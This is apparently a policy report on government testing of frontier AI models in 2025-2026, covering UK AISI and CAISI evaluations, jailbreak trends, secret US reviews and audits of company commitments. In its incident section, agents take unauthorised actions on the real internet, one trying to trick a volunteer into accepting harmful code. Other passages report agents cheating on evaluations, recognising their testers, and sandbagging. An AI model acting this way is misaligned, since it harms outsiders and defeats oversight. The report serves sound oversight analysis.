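### The Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025 the British institute brought together two years of results in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It gives results for groups of models and leaves most of them unnamed. The main figures appear in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*:

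- Models completed around half of the cyber tasks set at apprentice level in 2025, up from under 9% in 2023.
- In 2025 a model completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time, one that could call for ten years of human experience.
- The length of some cyber tasks that models can finish without direction was doubling about every eight months.
- Models were helping people without scientific training to succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them.
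- The time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method that gets round a model's rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every eight months, it grows eightfold in two years, from one hour to a full working day. By May 2026 the institute had found that this length was doubling every few months and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. Doubling every four months, for example, would mean a 64-fold increase in two years. A test result from the previous year can therefore be a poor guide to the model now on sale.

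The government describes the change in jailbreaking time as a roughly 40-fold improvement, which would turn ten minutes into nearly seven hours. This is progress against amateurs with only a few hours to spare, but it measures only how long the first person takes to find a method. If that person posts the method online, others can use it with no skill and in hardly any time. In February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the time human experts need may soon matter less.

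The government states that the report neither assesses the real-world risks of AI nor recommends policies. It also notes that safeguards vary between companies, but readers cannot find out which company's safeguards failed within minutes. The averages are probably more useful than a report on one model to a minister who wants to know how fast AI is advancing, but they are of almost no use to a hospital choosing between two models.

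The government promised further editions, but the institute's publications list includes none up to late October 2026. The institute has instead published results on particular subjects, and more of these name the model tested.

### Reports on Chinese models

CAISI's public evaluations have mostly covered Chinese models with openly available weights, which it can test without an agreement. It published a report on several DeepSeek models in September 2025. In a letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd credited CAISI's research with exposing serious security weaknesses in them (Budd, 2026). CAISI then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber skills, software engineering, science and mathematics. NIST called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

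CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April, was about eight months behind the frontier. Such estimates depend on dates as well as scores. For example, if a Chinese model released in April scores 60 on a combined scale, and an American model first scored 60 the previous August, the Chinese model is eight months behind.

The UK AISI tested the same DeepSeek model and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, only on cyber tasks. It found that they performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, and that the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The two institutes' results may be compatible, because a model can be closer to the frontier in hacking than in other skills, but quoting either figure alone as "the gap" would give an incomplete picture.

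A lag of some months is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a company cannot recall or repair other people's copies of a model once it has published the weights. It can still withdraw a closed model or add a filter after release.

The institutes jointly tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. The testers gave the model 41 tasks where it could try to turn a software weakness into a full exploit, which would let it run code of its choice on the target. Leading American models succeeded in 20 tasks and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

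Kimi K3 did better on a simulated company network that an attacker has to cross in 32 steps. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model completed the whole path in one of ten attempts after the testers gave it initial access. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. The network was deliberately vulnerable and undefended, which made the task easier than a real attack.

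With a long chain of steps, a small gain in reliability at each step can also greatly raise an agent's chance of finishing the attack. If an agent gets each step right 93% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes all 32 about 10% of the time (0.93³²). A new version that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete them all about 52% of the time.

The assessment found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot was not obliged to respond, and the institutes could not delay the release of the weights.

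CAISI's latest reports on Chinese models omit some content that earlier ones included. The AI Action Plan told CAISI to study whether these models repeat the Chinese government's talking points and, where appropriate, to publish the results. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in a letter to the commerce secretary that the latest evaluations reportedly left this out (Khanna 2026).

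### The international network's joint exercises

Several governments now have an institute of this kind, and they compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members tested AI agents in an exercise published in July 2025. Singapore's institute led the work on leaks of sensitive information and on fraud, and the UK AISI led the work on cybersecurity.

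The leak and fraud tests covered nine languages. Testers examined how safely two models behaved as agents. They also examined how well language models judged the agents' behaviour, since human judges would struggle to read every record in every language. If a judging model misses a leak in one language, the agent will look safer in that language than it is.

The organisers cared more about learning how to run such tests than about the scores. This is reasonable for a new kind of test, and institutes that share a method can later check one another's results. But the exercises have so far given the public little information about any product it can buy. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on good practice and unresolved questions.

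### How much the public can read

By December 2025 the UK AISI had evaluated more than 30 models and had shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The titles and summaries of its posts up to then publicly named five of these models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and the three Claude models in the alignment study. That is fewer than one in six, although the institute's research papers may mention others.

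CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. By then, it and its predecessor appear to have published five reports on named models: the two joint reports of 2024 and three on Chinese models. That is fewer than one report for every eight evaluations. But NIST's announcement suggests that the evaluations it counted were tests under CAISI's agreements with developers. If so, the reports on Chinese models should be excluded, leaving fewer than one report for every 20 evaluations.

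The two countries have since moved in different directions. In the first ten months of 2026 the UK AISI published results on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and three Chinese models, which is more named models than in its first two years. Most of these results, including those for GPT-5.5, cover only cyber skills and don't show whether a model would help somebody make a poison.

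In June, US officials ordered CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was incomplete. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out in mid-June, and the Kimi K3 assessment followed in July. By November, the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

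Company system cards disclose some of what government testers find, but the developers choose which findings to include. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI. Transformer takes this as a sign that the British institute, which has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff, does the job better. That may be true, but CAISI could also have reported faults that were classified or that the companies left out.

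| Kind of publication | Example | What an outsider can learn | What usually stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a partner's model | UK AISI on GPT-5.5 | How well one product performs in one field | Results in other fields |
| Results for a group of models | Trends Report | How fast AI is advancing | Which company has the weakest safeguards |
| Report on a foreign competitor | CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | How far a Chinese model is behind | Weaknesses of the American models it trails |
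| Company system card | OpenAI on GPT-5.6 | Faults that the company describes | Faults that it leaves out |

Americans can learn more from their government about Chinese models than about the models they are more likely to use at work. Secrecy makes sense where details would help an attacker, and developers might share less if every result were published. But neither reason justifies permanent secrecy about a fault the developer has already fixed. An institute could publish the model's name, the type of fault and the date it was fixed without explaining how to exploit it.

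### The 2026 incident at the UK AISI

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation that put outsiders at risk in late July 2026. Seven models made 122 attempts at challenges on simulated networks. In ten of these attempts, an agent took unauthorised action on the real internet, aimed at people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick a volunteer into accepting harmful code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused. The institute has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came close to causing it.

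The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. Some tasks contained mistakes that made them look impossible to solve by permitted means, which may have pushed the agents towards other methods. The institute found that these mistakes did not fully explain the agents' conduct, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

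Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model (21%). The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35 (3%). These percentages are not reliable estimates of how often each model misbehaves on its own, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left material online that later agents found and used.

The security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Within about an hour, the institute had ended every run of the evaluation, paused related work and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. It has since begun to restrict internet access in its simulated networks, monitor agents while they work and check that tasks have a permitted solution. It also planned a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. An update on 1 October described the security changes made by then and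 the remaining work.

The institute handled the disclosure better than most programmes in this field. It named the models, published the number of runs and admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved. Only seven months earlier, the government had announced that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, which may well have been accurate at the time.

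### What a test before release can establish

A model's success at a task is the strongest evidence a tester can get. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that it sets a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly, testers can also predict roughly how it will do on similar questions, but not how it would perform in an attack on a bank.

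Evaluators need to check even successful results, because an agent that finds the answer in the test environment gets the same score as one that breaks in as intended, unless someone reads the record of what it did. The UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

A failed attempt to make a model do something proves much less than a successful one, because the model may have had too little computing time, poor tools or badly worded instructions. The UK AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes both the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and the apparent speed of AI progress. An attacker with more patience or money may therefore succeed where the testers failed.

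A model might also recognise a test and behave differently. In April 2026 the institute put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, into one of its test environments and tried to conceal the agent's location from it. The agent identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity. The experiment showed that an agent can discover who is testing it, but not that it will then behave better. The institute has separately compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The July incident leaves a similar uncertainty, because the institute cannot say when the agents understood that their actions were real.

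Testers with only short access to a model can easily miss rare behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before wider use of Mythos Preview as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use. Government testers have the same problem. If an agent does something dangerous once in 5,000 hours of work, on average, testers who run it for 500 hours have about a 10% chance of seeing it happen. A company running 1,000 copies at once would see it about every five hours. The paper concludes that tests before release remain necessary but that control should depend more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

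Neither the UK AISI nor CAISI can delay a release, but other parts of the American government can. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the decision.

CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, to support the evaluation of AI before agencies buy it. A developer whose system did badly in an evaluation could lose government sales without any new law. That would be a consequence in Bovens's sense, but the public would learn the reason only if one of the two agencies published the result.

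## Disputes over access, secrecy and independence in government testing

Government testing of frontier models rests mostly on executive decisions and company promises, several of which changed in 2026. In June President Trump ordered a review of the strongest American models, with a classified threshold. In September his officials asked two companies to withhold new models from British testers, and he signed a voluntary safety accord with AI companies. By November, officials at CAISSI, as CAISI was then called, reportedly answered informally to the White House. That month a committee of British MPs argued that Britain could no longer rely on goodwill alone.

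### The classified threshold in Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to build a classified set of tests for AI models' hacking skills and to design a voluntary scheme for reviewing the strongest models before release.

A developer that joins the scheme can ask whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities exceed a set threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.

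Those 30 days come before the model goes to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together, so the public may wait longer. The partners are supposed to use the model to make critical infrastructure more secure. A water company, for example, could search its own control software for weaknesses before criminals get the same tool.

Nobody can use the order to sue the government. It also does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model, so a developer may refuse to take part. Refusing may be harder in practice, because in 2026 the same administration delayed an OpenAI model and imposed export controls on two Anthropic models.

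The review covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen would not be reviewed if it were mediocre at hacking. The order also does not explicitly give CAISI, the main federal tester, a role. Its parent, the Commerce Department, is only one of several bodies that the officials in charge must consult.

### Secret tests and outside assessors

There are good security reasons for keeping the tests secret. The NSA can base a task on a software flaw that few others know about, and publishing the task would reveal the flaw to attackers. A developer could also train its model to fail questions it knew in advance, or aim just below a known threshold to avoid the review.

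But secrecy also hides mistakes. Suppose the NSA sets 50 hacking tasks and reviews any model that solves at least 85% of them. If errors in the set-up make ten tasks impossible, a model that solves all the others scores 80% and is not reviewed. Some of the UK AISI's tasks contained errors in July 2026, and outsiders know about them only because the institute published its incident report.

In October the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal by Mingyan Liu to deal with this weakness. Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The proposal would bring in federally funded research centres, which universities and non-profits run for the government. Liu's candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

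These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts, which would keep the extra cost manageable. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. They would assess the evaluations, and federal agencies would still make the final decision.

The centres would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA, which belongs to the department that would appoint them. A laboratory may hesitate to embarrass an important client. The public would still have to take the classified results on trust. Even so, a second team with access to the tests would be much more likely to notice ten broken tasks.

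Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Without published criteria, a bank or a power company cannot find out how to qualify, or whether a competitor got early access on merit. The criteria could describe what a partner does and how well it protects its systems without disclosing anything about the tests.

### A framework the public could not read

Officials finished the voluntary scheme by the 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The tests and the threshold are classified. Constantin (2026) points out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself is unclassified, but the White House withheld it from the public.

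OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft of the framework when the White House went through it with staff from the largest technology companies on 4 August. Only participating companies, which also include Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, would learn the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook*. The companies therefore had a chance to shape the rules for their own review. Officials could hardly have designed a voluntary scheme without consulting them, but they could also have invited comments from hospitals, banks and independent researchers.

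The framework was still unpublished on 5 August, and two months later Liu found no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The security argument for secrecy is much weaker for the framework than for the tests, because explaining who runs the review, what happens if it finds a serious fault and whether Congress is told would not show anyone how to hack. The order leaves these questions open, and without the framework outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has promised to act on a fault that the government finds.

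Much of what outsiders know comes from leaks, as with the unpublished CAMLIS report. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three anonymous people familiar with the policy, who said that it would not apply to open-weight models and would concentrate on the best products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The exemption affects only open models capable enough to exceed the scheme's threshold, because weaker ones would fall below it anyway. That open models are less capable than the best closed ones is therefore a weak defence of the exemption. A review would be especially valuable for an open model above the threshold, because a developer cannot recall the weights after publishing them.

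This could happen soon. In 2026, the American and British institutes estimated that leading Chinese open models were about four to eight months behind the best closed models. If a closed model first exceeded the threshold in August 2026, an open model with the same skills could be expected between December 2026 and April 2027. Chinese developers might not join a voluntary American scheme anyway, but the reported exemption also covers American companies that publish their models' weights.

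### The request to keep models from British testers

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the UK AISI until American officials had tested them. Kelly (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. According to Kelly, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

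A senior American official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the government had applied this policy to every new frontier model. A government has a reasonable interest in examining a powerful hacking tool made at home before foreign officials, even friendly ones, get it. The claim about past policy is harder to reconcile with the British account. Narayan, the AI minister, had told Parliament in July that the UK AISI was getting early access to both companies' models. American testers may always have gone first, with the British following soon enough to finish before release. If so, September differed because the models went on sale before the British had tested them.

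The institute could still test the versions that any customer could buy, but not those with reduced safeguards, and it could no longer report a fault in time for the developer to fix it before launch. American customers could also be worse off, since recent system cards had credited the UK AISI, but not CAISI, with finding weaknesses.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the White House. The reversal became public 17 days after the request did, but the dates of the two decisions are unknown. Representatives of Trump and of the two companies did not immediately comment, and the administration does not seem to have explained the reversal.

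The episode weakens British ministers' main argument against compulsory testing, that unilateral rules could lead the country to lose access to foreign models. A foreign government interrupted Britain's access in September, when Britain had no such rules. Defenders of voluntary testing can still fairly say that access returned within weeks without a British law, and that the developers had not cut it off on their own initiative.

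A British law requiring developers to submit their models for testing before selling them there would not have removed the conflict. OpenAI would have faced a legal duty in London and a request from Washington, and it could have satisfied both by delaying its British launch a few weeks until the model had been tested. But if the American review had taken months, ministers would have had to choose between enforcing the law and letting British firms use the same tools as their competitors.

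### CAISSI and the White House

The day after the Telegraph's report, The Information said the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A senior Commerce Department official said the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. A White House official told The Information about coordination problems.

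In November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the administration had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers.

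The centre was in a weak position by then. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

Critics of the new arrangement fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, since CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little effect on the administration's decisions about Anthropic's models. The critics' fear is also reasonable, although no public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding. Outsiders would struggle to detect such a change because the centre has stopped publishing its research.

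The informality is more troubling than the White House's involvement. Presidents direct most federal agencies, and voters can judge presidents on the results. But if CAISI formally belongs to the Commerce Department and in practice takes instructions from the White House, the department and the White House can each refer Congress's questions to the other. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems.

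Cairncross's role also matters to the independence of the tests. His office reportedly asked the companies to withhold their models from the British. Order 14409 requires the NSA director to consult him about which models the government should review, and under the reported plan senior CAISSI officials would answer to him. His post could therefore give one official influence over which models American officials examine, who examines them and whether a foreign institute can check the work.

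The Associated Press compared AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls with dummies inside. That agency is also part of the executive branch, but it sets national safety standards and its researchers share the crash data with the public. Buyers can look up how a car performed without trusting the president or the manufacturer. CAISI could offer some of the same protection by publishing the main results of each evaluation on a fixed date, with the dangerous details removed.

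### The White House Accord and its auditors

On 29 September, five days after Politico's story about the British testers, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence". *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), reports that an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use the term. The Accord's commitments are voluntary, whereas a California law, SB 53, requires developers to disclose safety information. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", ABC News reported, but by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor whether they kept their commitments.

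The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Microsoft, which reportedly takes part in the framework for testing models, is not among the six companies.

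The companies therefore hire their own auditors. It is still unclear who will read the auditors' findings and whether a company can replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes. Listed companies also hire the accountants who audit them, but American law requires them to publish the auditor's opinion, and a public oversight board inspects the accounting firms and can punish bad work. The Accord does not appear to have created anything similar for AI.

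The auditors are also due a month before the standards, though an auditor usually checks a company's conduct against a standard. The gap does no harm if auditors spend January learning how the company works, but if each company and its auditor agree that month on what to measure, the standards might then follow what the companies already do.

Suppose an auditor finds that a company's engineers can switch off the monitoring of its most powerful internal model. If the contract keeps the report confidential, the company can fix the problem, or it can ignore the report and look for a more agreeable auditor next year. Ignoring it would be riskier if the auditor also had to send the report to a government body and publish a summary. Outside checks may still not improve safety, since requiring outside certification did not clearly improve the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

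The administration has used firmer language about incidents. On 9 October, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. It is unclear what penalty a developer would face for failing to report, or whether the public would see the reports.

### The British committee's case for legal powers

On 13 October, two days after news of the American reversal, British MPs questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on topics including their work with the UK AISI. The MPs had just heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain that they had left over safety concerns, and put this evidence to the companies. The institute and senior government officials appeared last, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry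 into AI security risks* (2026).

The hearing came closer to Bovens's idea of accountability than anything in the testing agreements, because a named forum questioned the developers in public. But if the committee dislikes the answers, it can only embarrass a company and put pressure on a minister. It cannot fine a developer or stop a release. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said officials had admitted that the government had still not decided how or when to act.

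The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. Labour, the governing party, holds seven of the committee's 11 seats, so the report would be hard to dismiss as an opposition attack. The committee calls the UK AISI's work invaluable but argues that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety. It lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, several of which correspond to cases from 2026.

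| Gap in British law | A case from 2026 |
|---|---|
| No statutory power to obtain models | The White House's request interrupted the UK AISI's access |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Developers chose which government findings to put in their system cards |
| No mandatory reporting of incidents | The UK AISI chose to publish its report on the July incident |
| No power to restrict or halt a release | The UK AISI found faults in models but could not delay them |
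| Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights four days after testers reported weak safeguards |

The Kimi K3 case also shows the limits of a national law. The committee notes that most leading developers are American or Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction. A British power to stop a product could keep it off the British market, but could not delete weights that people elsewhere had already downloaded. The committee therefore also wants an international convention on AI safety, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of large economies.

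The committee expects that more than one law will be needed. Alongside a convention and specific rules for known risks, it suggests a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies for people who suffer harm, and criminal penalties for misusing models. Access powers help only if testers find the fault. The duty to prevent harm could change developers' incentives more than access powers alone, because developers would have a reason to look for faults that no tester had thought of.

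The UK AISI has not presented itself as the body to exercise such powers, and its founding paper rules out a regulatory role. Parliament could still do what the committee wants by giving a separate regulator the power to demand a model or halt its release, and keeping the institute as the technical adviser that tests it. Medical AI already has a similar division between adviser and certifier.

Such a division might also ease the fear that developers will share less with testers who can punish them, but it would not remove that fear, because the regulator would need to see the institute's findings before acting on them. The committee says that a government that answers to Parliament must decide what risk is acceptable. At present, a developer can decide this for British users unless another law applies.

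### The government's response

British ministers have left open the possibility of a testing law but have not proposed one. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the UK AISI statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Under this approach, the medical regulator oversees medical AI and the financial regulator oversees AI in banks. The approach works less well when a model causes trouble before it is part of any product, as the agents in the UK AISI's July 2026 test did.

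After the incidents of that summer, the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked the government on 4 September whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. Three days later Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs that AI agents had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended". In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which leaves room for a law without committing the government to one.

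The prime minister, Andy Burnham, came closest to answering the committee on 30 November, when Byrne questioned him about the dangers of AI. Burnham said he wanted to mark "the start of a new conversation about AI" and read from a letter that the UK AISI had sent him the day before. The institute warned that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. It added that how far this could go is highly uncertain. Byrne (2026) writes in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that the prime minister set out new AI safety principles that took up many of the committee's own.

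Burnham also promised to publish the institute's letter that afternoon. The institute, an adviser without legal powers, had put its warning before Parliament within about a day. The warning did not lead to a testing law, and in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory independent testing.

The government does not appear to have published a formal response to *Guardrails for growth* by early December. By convention it has two months to reply to a committee's report, so its response is due around 18 January 2027.

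## Audits of company promises and of disclosure required by law

British ministers have to decide whether to keep relying on AI companies' promises or turn them into law, and other governments have tried both. In 2023 the White House obtained promises that included testing by outsiders, and researchers later scored what the companies published about keeping them. California and the European Union have since made some disclosure compulsory. Comparing the two approaches is difficult because most large developers made the promises and are now subject to both laws.

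### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies made the commitments in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The first of the eight commitments was to red-team models internally and externally, with attention to weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and social harms such as bias. Others covered protecting model weights from theft, rewarding outsiders who report faults, and publishing reports on what each model can and cannot do. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues, but nobody set up a way to monitor compliance.

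Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies on them, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 items out of 30 (83%), and Apple lowest, with four (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places.

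Companies scored worst on the security of model weights. The study gives their average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because it lists Palantir at 0% in the text and 100% in the table. Companies averaged 34% on rewards for reporting faults and 35% on red teaming. Half of them got the point for external red teaming, but only five had published the results of adversarial testing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every kind of risk listed in the commitment.

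The best average, 92% for watermarking, is misleading. Companies whose models produce only text received those points automatically.

### How a document becomes a score

The companies had promised, for example, a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" red-teaming programme that drew on independent experts for every major release. To earn the point for external red teaming, a company had to describe an organised exercise devoted to it, say what the outside testers did, and distinguish their work from its own staff's. A bug bounty, a standing offer to pay people who report faults, did not count.

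| Company | What the scorers found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tests by outside biosecurity experts; participation in the 2023 DEF CON contest | 1 |
| Stability AI | Participation in the 2023 DEF CON contest | 1 |
| Adobe | Work with outside security researchers, including a bug bounty | 0 |
| Amazon | No relevant evidence | 0 |

Stability AI's point seems generous, because the DEF CON contestants attacked language models, while the company's main product in the study was an image generator. A single contest is also not a programme for every major release. Amazon may have deserved more than zero, since the scorers noted under another item that it reported using external red teams but did not publish their results. Amazon's brief mention may have fallen short of the required description, but it was relevant evidence. The extra point would have raised Amazon's total from 66.7% to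 70%.

A score of zero means only that the scorers did not find a sufficient document. The company may have done no testing, tested without publishing the results, or published something that the search missed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. Withholding details of a company's security may even be prudent where they would help a thief. A score of one does not show that the testers were competent or that the company fixed the problems they found.

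Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Because about half the answers were yes, two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time, so the rubric left a good deal to interpretation. Small differences between companies therefore mean little, but the 21-item gap between OpenAI and Apple is too large to be explained by differences in interpretation.

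Some companies rated themselves more generously. Salesforce cited its bug bounty as proof that it rewarded outsiders for finding faults, but did not say that the bounty covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show compliance, and that companies publish progress reports, perhaps after six months. The White House Accord of 2026 also began without a published monitoring plan.

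### What companies disclose about outside testing

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores developers on what they disclose across 100 items, from training data to effects on society. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that 13 companies scored about 41 on average, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies usually named the tests they had run but often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat them, and only some let outsiders test a model before release.

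The fall from 58 to 41 is not a reliable measure of growing secrecy, because the researchers had rewritten many of the items and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, but they too faced different questions from the year before. Cases where a company stopped publishing something are better evidence. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

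Reviews from 2026 describe similar problems with system cards. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that the cards often refer to outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about the evaluators' methods, and that reporting varies even within one company. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results because the results depended on internal tools, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. Anthropic still gave more information on some points than OpenAI and Google.

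Disclosure is poorer for AI agents than for the models inside them. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 23 of 30 agents came with no data from outside testing, and only four had their own system card. A hospital that buys a scheduling agent may find many published tests of the underlying language model but none of the agent itself.

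Companies' safety frameworks, which explain how they will handle catastrophic risks, also score badly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The low scores may partly reflect how new the field is, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But the frameworks matter more now that California requires large developers to follow their own.

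### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits. SB 53 instead requires developers to publish information. According to National Law Review, developers must publish a report with each frontier model they release, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks and use independent evaluators, though the law does not require them to use such evaluators.

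Brookings notes that the law largely codifies what major companies said they were already doing. The legislators agreed in a finding reproduced by *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), but added that not every developer's reporting was "consistent and sufficient". The White House study supports both points. By the end of 2024, 12 of its 16 companies had described the appropriate uses of their main model or system. OpenAI, the top scorer overall, was among the four that had not done so, in the scorers' judgement. A large developer that does not disclose intended uses today may be breaking the law.

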